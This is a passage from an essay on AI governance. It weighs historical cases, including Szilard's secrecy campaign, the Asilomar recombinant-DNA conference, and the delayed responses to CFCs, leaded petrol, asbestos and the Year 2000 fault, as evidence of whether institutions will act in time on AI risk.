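The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better test of that, because the leaders had strong personal reasons to avoid a nuclear war. Sinick found that they made many poor decisions before and during the crisis. Even if the chance of all-out war was only 1%, he counted their conduct as evidence against elites handling AI well. MIRI warned that this was a guess from a shallow investigation. The leaders did avoid war, though it is hard to say how much of that was luck. The case still weakens Shah's argument that people take care when their own lives are at stake.

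Sinick also looked briefly at cyberwarfare and at the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Experts disagreed so much about cyberwarfare that he would probably have needed dozens of hours to form a view. He summarised the first hundred pages of one book about the chemicals and thought the response to them might have been surprisingly swift.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Katja Grace examined two more hopeful episodes for MIRI in 2015. The first began in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled the Nazis for England, saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. If a particle striking a nucleus released two more particles, each could strike another nucleus, and the energy released would grow enormously. Szilard patented the idea in 1934. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), the War Office refused to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty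 accepted it in 1936.

The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that leading British physicists thought the reaction would not work, suspected Szilard of wanting money, and disliked secrecy in science. Szilard had predicted the problem, writing that "it will appear to many people premature to take some action" until it was too late.

In January 1939 Szilard learned that other scientists had split uranium with neutrons. A bomb now seemed possible if each split released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei. Szilard asked the physicist Enrico Fermi to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, promising to cable if American scientists agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published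 its finding that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing. That month Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay their papers. Szilard's friends then recruited others. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to cooperate, and a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back its results.

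The French refused, and on 7 April Joliot cabled that he would publish. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and they feared losing credit and funding. A mistaken news release had also led them to believe that an American group had already published the important result. Later in April, Joliot's team reported that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the report persuaded many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

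MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's study, ends its account of the secrecy effort at about that point. Weart shows that the effort revived in 1940 and succeeded. Szilard and Albert Einstein had warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, and the government had formed a committee on uranium. Szilard hoped the committee would impose secrecy, but in April 1940 he got only an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

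Physicists withheld nuclear research one paper at a time. Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down and keep a chain reaction going. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but agreed after a senior colleague persuaded him. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption and abandoned it for a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner at Princeton to delay a paper. Turner had not realised that it described the easiest route to a bomb.

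In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that route without realizing it was connected to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him all papers on fission before publication. Within a few weeks, and without government involvement, his group controlled what American scientists published on the subject. By then German troops were pursuing the defeated French army, and objections that had seemed decisive a year earlier carried much less weight.

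Once the government took over, the scientists who had raised the alarm had much less influence. In 1945 Szilard and several colleagues worked on a report urging the United States to demonstrate the bomb before using it against Japan. According to the Nuclear Museum, a scientific panel that included Fermi rejected it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) recounts that in 1946 Congress gave a new commission ownership of all material usable in bombs and banned sharing information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy. American hopes of a lasting monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. An international agency followed in 1957 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever had it.

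Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons. She also found no sign that the uranium committee caused American work to speed up later. The campaign shows that scientists can agree to keep knowledge from an enemy. It is much weaker evidence about whether they will slow their own research, because Szilard planned for friendly laboratories to keep sharing results privately. His own side built the bomb, so the campaign was not an adequate response to the danger of nuclear weapons in general.

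### The Asilomar conference

In the second episode, scientists did stop their own work. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The laboratory planned to put the combined DNA, known as recombinant DNA, back into the bacterium. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) describes how the biologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and stopped the experiment.

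At a meeting in 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier method that could combine DNA from any two organisms. Scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers. The academy set up a committee led by Berg, which in July 1974 called for a voluntary halt to some types of experiments. Apparently everyone complied, including scientists who thought the halt was unnecessary.

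In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether to resume the research. Most were scientists, but lawyers, journalists and officials also came. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research harmed someone. His talk frightened the audience, and the next day they recommended assigning experiments to four levels of precaution and deferring the most dangerous ones. The organisers had tried to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus, but participants insisted on one and overwhelmingly approved the recommendations. James Watson, who had signed the call for a halt, was among those who voted against them.

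The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants. Companies followed them voluntarily, and more rigorously than most academic laboratories. Congress considered a ban, but Berg believes it later lost interest because of the prospect of commercial products. Federal regulation never went beyond the guidelines, although one local council, in Cambridge, temporarily banned the research and then set up a review board of mostly non-scientists. The NIH relaxed its rules as evidence of safety accumulated, and by 2015 they placed few limits on the work.

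The feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent, so nobody can tell whether the precautions would have worked. To show how much this matters, Grace supposes that dangerous organisms escape about once a month and that better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The procedures solve half the problem if the organisms cause a brief stomach ache, but if one outbreak would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by only a month.

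There were other reasons to doubt the process. The weakened bacteria that scientists developed as a safeguard were hardier than they had believed. Researchers tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. The organisers excluded biological weapons and human genetic engineering from the agenda, and they declined to publish a dissenting group's view at length. Still, the scientific community paused exciting research for seven months because of a danger that nobody had observed. This supports the optimists, though it does not show that the community would have stopped for good.

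Grace compared Asilomar with AI safety on six traits that might make early work on a risk unlikely to succeed: the problem is new, few respected scientists are worried, the prediction is complicated, the remedy has few other uses, there is little feedback on whether it works, and people act at least fifteen years ahead. Asilomar roughly matched AI on four of them. The differences were that many leading biologists were worried and the danger was immediate. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers five or more years away. The difference in scientific concern has shrunk since 2015, now that researchers such as Shah lead safety work inside AI companies.

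Later attempts to repeat Asilomar did less well. Scientists tried a similar process for stem-cell research, where the disputes were mainly ethical, and it failed. After researchers developed CRISPR, a precise gene-editing tool, scientists called in 2015 for a pause on changes to human embryos that descendants would inherit. Vermeer reports that in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and that other researchers had known of his work and had not stopped it. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. When some scientists again called for a worldwide pause, other leading scientists opposed it.

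### Searches for similar cases

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) looked for cases that resembled AI safety more closely than Asilomar did. AI Impacts searched the internet, asked colleagues and offered a bounty for leads. Rick Korzekwa then spent about half an hour on each of twenty cases and scored them from 0 to 10 on Grace's six traits and on the severity of the threat. The survey gave the most weight to how early people acted and how little feedback they had, which together made up about two thirds of the total.

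No case scored higher than Szilard's 7.24, though eleven scored above Asilomar's 5.70. Antibiotic resistance came closest to Szilard's score, at 7.11. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that people might take too little penicillin and make microbes resistant to it, but Korzekwa did not establish what effect the warning had. He considered six cases worth more study.

The scores were very uncertain. More than half the cases had an upper estimate above Szilard's score, so a longer study could easily change the ranking. The scores also measure how closely a case resembled AI safety, not whether anyone solved the problem, so the survey provides no success rate.

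The survey's most useful finding is that even people preparing for problems that seemed to allow little practice usually had some chance to learn from feedback. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss planned their mountain defences after watching other countries fight. AI Impacts suggested that feedback may be common enough that AI developers will get it too, as Shah expects, or that AI may be unusual in providing so little. The survey doesn't settle which is right, because that depends on whether weak AI systems fail in the same ways as strong ones.

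In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), Loke asked when private actors reduce a technology's risks to others with little government involvement. Loke also started from twenty leads and spent one to two hours on each. Loke scored each effort 1, 3 or 5 on three criteria: whether private actors led it, whether it dealt with harm to third parties, and whether it concerned technology. The first and third criteria counted twice as much as the second, so an effort with the lowest score for harm to third parties could still average 4.2 out of 5, although that criterion is the most relevant to catastrophic AI risk.

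Loke judged seven cases somewhat similar to AI and dropped one for lack of information. The remaining six included Szilard's campaign, Asilomar, attempts by biology journals to restrict dangerous papers, and the screening of orders by companies that make synthetic DNA. Five factors seemed to make such efforts more likely:

- The danger was prominent.
- The government might step in if private actors did nothing.
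- The field was small.
- Gatekeepers such as journals or large customers gave their support.
- So did some respected scientists.

The last three have conflicting implications for AI. The AI field is very large, but Loke noted that the relevant community might be only the groups trying to build AGI. Four companies controlled 80% of the synthetic DNA market, which made agreement easier, and large drug companies pressed them to screen their customers. Governments often made private rules official afterwards, but the official rules weren't always stronger. For example, American health officials' guidance on synthetic DNA was weaker than either of the industry's own standards.

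Loke acknowledged that the study's scores were subjective, that it covered only six cases, and that many of them came from biotechnology. Loke also doubted that anyone could separate the effects of the five factors. Szilard's campaign, for example, succeeded without any threat of government regulation.

### Technologies that people held back

Competition is a main reason to doubt that AI companies will act, so cases where people gave up large gains are especially relevant. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have profited from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three, and Korzekwa drew lessons from them in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023).

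One case was geoengineering, which includes spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. Another was nuclear power. Some countries banned it, and safety rules made American plants ten times as expensive to build. The third was deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. Ethics boards rarely allow this, but it might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month.

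Korzekwa concluded that social norms can overcome very large incentives, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists are especially influential while a technology is young. For years climate researchers treated geoengineering as taboo. After the editor of a major journal broke the taboo, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold in two years. Accidents also have lasting effects, and opponents of nuclear power still cite accidents that happened decades ago. Regulators have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

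These cases show that restraint is possible, but not how common it is, because the project looked only for cases of restraint. Korzekwa's biggest doubt was whether anyone had really been tempted to pursue the technologies. For instance, much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air for the public, which power companies can't sell, whereas AI companies can sell what they make. The restraint was also not always wise. Korzekwa thinks public support for current nuclear safety rules is badly mistaken, so the nuclear case shows that institutions can stop a technology, but not that they can judge which dangers justify stopping one.

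He also saw reasons why norms might work less well on AI. The field is no longer young, and a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so slowing their construction reduces the risk roughly in proportion. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, even restraint as strong as that on nuclear power would not be enough.

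### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer's study for RAND, an American research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people were already recommending parts of their governance as models for AI. The study is therefore useful for checking popular comparisons, but its cases are a sample of the technologies people talk about rather than of comparable technologies in general.

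Encryption is the only one of the four cases in which Vermeer found that governance had mostly failed. In the 1970s academics invented a form of encryption that suited ordinary commerce, and the US National Security Agency tried to limit its spread. After a public dispute, the agency consulted academics, who accepted a limited security review of their research. That consensus faded as banks and online shops came to need strong encryption while the government still restricted its export. The restrictions probably slowed its spread, but determined users got it anyway. The restrictions also led companies to build weak encryption into technical standards, and researchers were still finding the resulting security holes in 2023.

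Vermeer concluded that the right model depends on how dangerous AI turns out to be and what it takes to build. If AI is very dangerous and needs scarce equipment that inspectors can track, something like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work. If dangerous systems are cheap to build, controls on equipment may fail, and shared norms like those in genetics would matter more. Either way, people have to agree on the danger first. Vermeer pointed out that the 2023 call for a pause in AI development came without such agreement, and even many of those who signed it ignored it.

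The study defines a governance failure as a bad outcome caused by a breach of existing controls. By this definition, a government that never sets any controls cannot fail, even though pessimists about AI mostly fear that governments will do nothing or act too late.

More recent projects have used history mainly to start discussion. RAND's *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (2025) describes a workshop that gave participants three historical case studies alongside imagined societies of 2045. Lessons from the nuclear age were one of two themes at a February 2026 roundtable in Washington, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants often compared AI with nuclear weapons. Neither event adds much evidence about how often institutions succeed.

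### Typical or merely famous

| Study | Question | Choice of cases | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | How well do policy-makers handle events like the invention of AGI? | Compared candidates with AGI on six criteria | 7 | Small reason for concern, mainly from 2008 |
| Grace | Did well-known early action on a risk work, and does it resemble AI safety? | Took cases that people already cited as successes | 2 | Partial success against Germany; no real danger at Asilomar |
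| AI Impacts (early action) | Has anyone acted decades ahead with little feedback? | Searched, asked colleagues, offered a bounty | 20 | No clear example; six worth more study |
| Loke | When do private actors reduce a technology's risks themselves? | Searched, asked colleagues, scored for similarity | 20 leads, 6 kept | Rare; five factors seem to help |
| AI Impacts (restraint) | What stops people pursuing valuable technologies? | Took cases in which people held back | 3 | Norms and regulation can outweigh large incentives |
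| Vermeer | Which past forms of governance might suit AI? | Took models that influential people recommend | 4 | Depends on the danger, the equipment and agreement |

The studies agree most clearly that people act when a danger seems close. Physicists who had rejected secrecy in 1939 accepted it in 1940, after Germany had overrun much of Europe. The risks that biologists discussed at Asilomar came from experiments they could already do. This supports Shah's view that warning shots change behaviour, but it also means people may act too late if the most dangerous AI systems give little warning.

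There is less agreement about the effect of commercial pressure. Several observers thought it would make a voluntary halt harder today than in 1975, yet companies followed the Asilomar guidelines more carefully than universities did. These observations can both be true, because biotechnology companies had strong reasons to follow rules that let their research continue, whereas a halt would have cost them much more than following the rules did.

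The agreement between the studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share cases and methods. Grace, AI Impacts and Loke all discuss Szilard and Asilomar, and Vermeer also covers Asilomar, so praise for Asilomar in all four is evidence about only one conference. AI Impacts took most of its criteria from Grace's work, and Loke cites both.

Loke's search comes closest to testing whether these successes are typical. If they were, a search through twenty leads should have found others that went about as well, but the two most successful of Loke's six cases were the two that were already famous. Efforts in nanotechnology and synthetic biology failed, and the journals' restrictions had low to moderate success. The law professor who wrote Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* initially knew of only one case in which scientists halted their research until they could meet to discuss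 its risks, and ended with at least two, plus several doubtful ones.

Szilard and Asilomar probably keep appearing in these studies because they are famous. But searching the internet and asking colleagues will miss problems that someone fixed quietly, so the true success rate could be higher than the studies suggest.

Neither famous case clearly meets the standard of an adequate response. Szilard's campaign delayed one country's access to a weapon that another country built, and the biologists at Asilomar guarded against a danger that hardly existed. The cases are fair evidence that scientists notice dangers and sometimes act against their own interests, but weak evidence that such action prevents serious harm. A fairer study would take the dangers that credible scientists had pointed out by some date and measure how long anyone took to act on each one.

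## How long institutions took to act on early warnings

Both the first warnings and the remedies can be dated for four hazards: CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators), leaded petrol, asbestos and the Year 2000 computer fault. All four are famous, so they are not a fair sample, but the dates help us compare how long people took to act and what delayed them.

The length of the delay depends on which events mark its start and end. The table measures two intervals, both starting when a competent person first gave reasons to expect serious harm. The first ends when a national government first required someone to act, and the second when rules or repairs had ended nearly all new use of the hazard.

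| Hazard | First credible warning | First binding action | Effective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, US ban in most spray cans (4 years); 1987, Montreal Protocol (13 years) | 1996, production almost ends in rich countries (22 years) |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1922 | 1973, limits on lead in all petrol (51 years) | 1996, ban for road vehicles (74 years) |
| Asbestos, UK | 1898 | 1931, dust rules for some factory work (33 years) | 1999, ban on all types (101 years) |
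| Year 2000 fault, US | 1971 | 1998, presidential order to federal agencies (27 years) | 1999, most critical repairs finished (28 years) |

### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs sold well because they hardly react with anything, which made them safer to handle than the gases they replaced. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this stability was also a danger. CFCs last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, the layer of air more than 10 kilometres up that holds about 90% of the atmosphere's ozone, according to IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025). Ultraviolet light there splits chlorine atoms off the CFCs. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules because the reactions don't use it up. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer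 and cataracts.

In 1977, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, American regulators proposed a ban on CFCs in most spray cans, and it took effect from 1978. Spray cans were an easy place to start because pump sprays and other propellants were cheap and many customers had already switched. Companies went on using CFCs in refrigerators, foam and electronics. European governments did less. In 1980 they froze CFC production capacity and agreed to cut use in spray cans by 30%.

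A 1980 European Commission paper (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339*) quotes the US National Academy of Sciences' best estimate that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone, with a range of 5 to 28%. Over the next few years the academy lowered its estimates to less than 5%, and political interest faded.

In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third each spring. No model had predicted this. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001) calls the discovery essentially a matter of luck, because it came from research with another purpose. Farman took a similar view of the response, writing in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the danger might be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement".

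Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. That would not have been enough for the ozone layer to recover. But governments had agreed to review the targets as the science developed, and they tightened the targets twice within five years. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996.

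DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, spent most of this period opposing regulation. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. It searched for substitutes, then largely gave up around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely and the substitutes looked expensive. In 1986 it began to support international limits. Early in March 1988, three senators asked its chairman to honour the 1975 promise, and he refused. Later that month an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

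The new evidence explains the timing of that announcement, but DuPont may also have had commercial motives, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue and it was well placed to sell the replacements. DuPont could dispute the evidence but not suppress it, because most of it came from universities and government agencies that published their results.

Ozone loss threatened nearly everyone, especially people not yet born, while manufacturers and their customers paid for the change. According to a United Nations estimate in slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network, action since 1987 will prevent 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract. Governments acted after the ozone had begun to thin but before most of the expected illness, so by that measure their response was close to adequate.

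### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM), found that a lead compound prevented "knock", the premature ignition of fuel in the company's more powerful engines. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013), trace the first warning to 1922, when another chemist told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level. When the Surgeon General asked GM about this, Midgley answered that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

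In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within days of one another, some after hallucinating. Another 35 had severe symptoms. New York banned leaded gasoline, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General held a conference, after which the manufacturer suspended sales. Several leading doctors wanted the industry to prove that the fuel was safe before selling it again.

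A committee then spent seven months examining 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that wider use might change that conclusion and urged the Public Health Service to keep studying the question. The service never did, and for the next 40 years GM and the Ethyl Corporation, which GM had founded with DuPont and Standard Oil to make the additive, carried out and paid for all the research on it.

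The episode weakens the case for relying on warning shots. The accident killed people, made headlines, had an obvious cause and briefly stopped sales. But officials concluded only that the factories were dangerous, and learned nothing from it about the slow poisoning of the public, which was the larger risk and the one experts had warned about in 1922.

Alcohol could substitute for lead. In 1921 Midgley drove a car to an engineers' meeting on fuel containing 30% alcohol and praised its performance, though he put the cost of making alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon. By April 1925 he and his superior were telling the press that lead was the only material available. Outsiders could hardly check this claim because GM's papers from the period stayed closed until 1991, as *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Environmental History) explains. In 1933 government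 tests found that fuel with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, but nobody published the results.

The leaded gasoline industry's main scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the lead additive with others in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with each other. Patterson then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

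GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, turned against leaded petrol in 1970. It planned to fit its cars with catalytic converters to meet new air pollution rules, and lead ruins the platinum in them. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could have relied on the converters to end the sale of leaded petrol, but its medical officers insisted on a separate health rule because lead might return if someone found a replacement for platinum. The EPA issued that rule in 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won, then lost on appeal in 1976. Between 1976 and 1980, the use of lead in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

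Children bore much of the harm from leaded petrol, through permanent brain damage. Refiners and motorists paid for the phase-out. Other countries ended its use at very different speeds, and Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

### Asbestos

*Asbestos* (Gee and Greenberg, 2001) describes what happened to several early warnings about asbestos. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1906 a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in an asbestos textile factory. The same year a London doctor told a government inquiry about a patient who said he was the only one of ten people in his workroom who had not died young. Nobody checked the story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918 some American and Canadian insurers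 were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

A government study of 363 British workers in 1930 found that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did two thirds of those with at least 20 years in the job. The rules that followed in 1931 covered only parts of the manufacturing process and left out builders and insulation workers, who often breathed the most dust. The authorities brought two prosecutions in the next 37 years. The Independent quotes a letter in which one company director suggested to another "stretching the regulations for our own ends".

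Companies also tried to control the evidence. In 1953 Turner Brothers, a large British manufacturer, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its workers. He found that those with 20 years' exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, and published this in 1955 although the directors tried to stop him. By 1964 most experts also accepted that asbestos causes mesothelioma, a cancer that can follow only months of exposure and usually kills within a year of diagnosis, but Britain did not ban asbestos until 35 years later.

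Asbestos has benefits, including protection against fire, but substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s, and some American refineries had used mineral wool instead since the 1940s. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow switch on industry cartels and the low price of asbestos, which did not include the cost of the damage asbestos caused. Workers, their families, insurers, health services and the owners of contaminated buildings bore that cost. A Dutch study estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have prevented harm to about 34,000 of the expected 52,600 victims.

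The diseases caused by asbestos take between 10 and 40 years to appear. By the time doctors could measure the effect of one decade's dust, factories had usually become cleaner, and managers could say that the results no longer applied. Nobody could prove them wrong for another 20 years or more. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". AI developers could make the same excuse much sooner, since they may have replaced a model before anyone finishes studying the harm it did.

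### The Year 2000 computer fault

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. A payroll or loan system might miscalculate ages and interest, or stop working. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but hardly anyone acted. The US Social Security Administration, which has to calculate benefits far in advance, began repairs in 1989. More people became alarmed after the consultant Peter de Jager wrote about the problem in *Computerworld* in 1993. In February 1998 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to make sure that it didn't cause any critical government programme to fail.

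The organisations at risk from the Y2K fault owned the faulty systems, so they had good reason to pay for repairs. Many companies were at first reluctant to disclose their progress on repairs because they feared lawsuits. In October 1998, Congress gave them some legal protection for sharing what they knew. Estimates of the total cost were about $100 billion for the United States and at least $300 billion for the world.

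Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, which is what we would expect whether the Y2K repairs had worked or the danger had been exaggerated. A special committee of the US Senate concluded that the work had averted a crisis, but the Australian economist John Quiggin thought much of it had been wasted.

The best evidence that people overstated the danger of the Y2K bug comes from comparing those who spent a lot on it with those who spent little. Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less than the United States or Britain and did not fare noticeably worse. Fewer than a third of American schools had finished repairing their critical systems by September 1999, and many small businesses had done nothing, yet few reported trouble.

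But the groups differed in other ways. Russia relied less on computers. Countries that started late could install software that American companies had already corrected and skip testing equipment that others had found safe. Small organisations could correct a wrong date by hand, which a large bank could not do for millions of accounts. The most useful comparison would be with large banks or telephone companies that did no repairs, but there were practically none.

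Tests and isolated failures are better evidence. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at one of its car plants, the security system shut down and people could not get out. In 2000, an uncorrected hospital program in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong Down's syndrome screening results. So the fault was real and could cause serious harm. The predictions of widespread blackouts were probably wrong, and the last part of the money, spent on small organisations and simple devices, probably achieved little.

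Some Y2K repairs only postponed the problem. Instead of storing years as four digits, many programmers made their software read low two-digit years, often those up to 20, as belonging to the 2000s. This was cheaper, but a few of these systems failed in January 2020.

### The European Environment Agency's case studies

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) is the best-known attempt to study such delays together. It contains 14 case histories, including asbestos and CFCs. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. They asked each author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, what it cost and what others could learn.

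Institutions usually took years or decades to act effectively on warnings, and in some cases more than a century. Officials often had enough information well before they acted, but it did not reach the right people, or short-term economic and political interests outweighed it. They also treated a lack of evidence as evidence of safety when nobody had looked. British officials identified BSE, or "mad cow disease", in 1986 but did not begin to study whether cows passed it to their calves until 1989. In the meantime, the government reassured the public by citing the lack of evidence for such transmission, which was later found to occur.

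A second volume followed in 2013, with chapters on leaded petrol, mercury and tobacco smoke among others. Its closing chapter, the European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* (2013), describes a world that had become quicker to adopt technology since 2001 and slower to make policy about it, though this is the editors' impression rather than a measurement.

The volumes support the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious or irreversible threats without waiting for strong proof. Critics of the principle, whose case Cambridge Network summarises, call it a blunt instrument that kills new technologies. They can fairly complain of selection bias in the evidence, because every history in the first volume concerns a hazard that proved real after people had thought it harmless. Many contributors had also taken part in the events they describe, including Farman,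 who wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Greenberg, who had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases.

The editors admitted both points. They replied that they had asked industry representatives for cases of unnecessary precaution and had found none convincing, though people had suggested the Year 2000 bug.

The 2013 volume gave a fuller answer. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 hazards that somebody had called a false alarm in health or environmental regulation. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted and if scientists later had high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the suspected risk did not exist. They sorted the cases as follows:

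- 28 were real risks, among them acid rain and the loss of the ozone layer.
- 31 were still undecided.
- 12 were alarms on which regulators had never acted, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism.
- 7 looked harmless only because critics had considered one part of the risk.
- 6 were cases where reducing one risk would have increased another.
- 4 were genuine false alarms.

One of the four false alarms was the American response to swine flu in 1976. After 12 soldiers fell ill and one died, scientists feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and within about four months Congress had paid for enough vaccine for the whole population. One adviser suggested storing the vaccine until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed it. The epidemic did not come, and the government stopped after vaccinating 40 million people, when doctors reported a rare nerve disease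 among them. By mid-December they had counted 107 cases and six deaths. The other three were a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin, long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

Four false alarms out of 88 cases is about 5%, but that underestimates how often accusations of false alarm are right. Of the 32 cases with a clear answer on whether the risk was real, four, or 12.5%, were false alarms. If all 31 undecided hazards turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 35 out of 63, or more than half. Hansen and Tickner also required firm evidence of safety, which is hard to get for any chemical, and they acknowledged that other researchers might classify the cases differently. Their categories also don't capture cases where the risk is real but regulation costs far more than it is worth.

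The count is evidence against the claim that regulators constantly chase imaginary dangers, since critics who looked for examples found few good ones. To address the complaint about selection, the agency would also have needed to look for real hazards that governments dealt with quickly. Its 2001 introduction lists several possible American examples, including the ban on CFCs in spray cans and an early restriction on infected sheep meat that may have helped keep out BSE. Without a count of such cases, the two volumes show how delays happen but not how common they are.

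### What separated fast responses from slow ones

A substitute or repair was available in all four main cases, so availability alone explains little about how quickly institutions acted. It mattered more whether a powerful company stood to gain from the change. DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs, and GM needed unleaded petrol for its catalytic converters. In both cases, binding rules followed or grew much stricter within a few years. Asbestos also fits this pattern, since no comparable manufacturer broke with the rest of the industry.

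Who controlled the evidence could also explain how quickly institutions acted in three cases. Companies paid for most of the research on lead and had privileged access to asbestos workers, and both hazards lasted for generations. University and government scientists did most of the research on ozone, and the first ban came within four years of the first warning.

The Year 2000 fault is the only case in which the people who could fix the problem would also have suffered most of the harm. It supports Shah's view that self-interest makes people act. But it was also the only hazard with a fixed deadline, and engineers could test for it by changing a clock. One case is not enough to tell how much each of these three advantages mattered. AI developers may have the same self-interest, but they have no fixed deadline and no comparably simple test.

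Visible disasters have only sometimes led to lasting action, and institutions have also acted without them. The Antarctic ozone hole was reported two years before the Montreal Protocol and probably helped bring it about. The deaths in New Jersey halted sales of leaded petrol only briefly. The American ban on CFCs in spray cans and most of the Year 2000 repairs came without a disaster.

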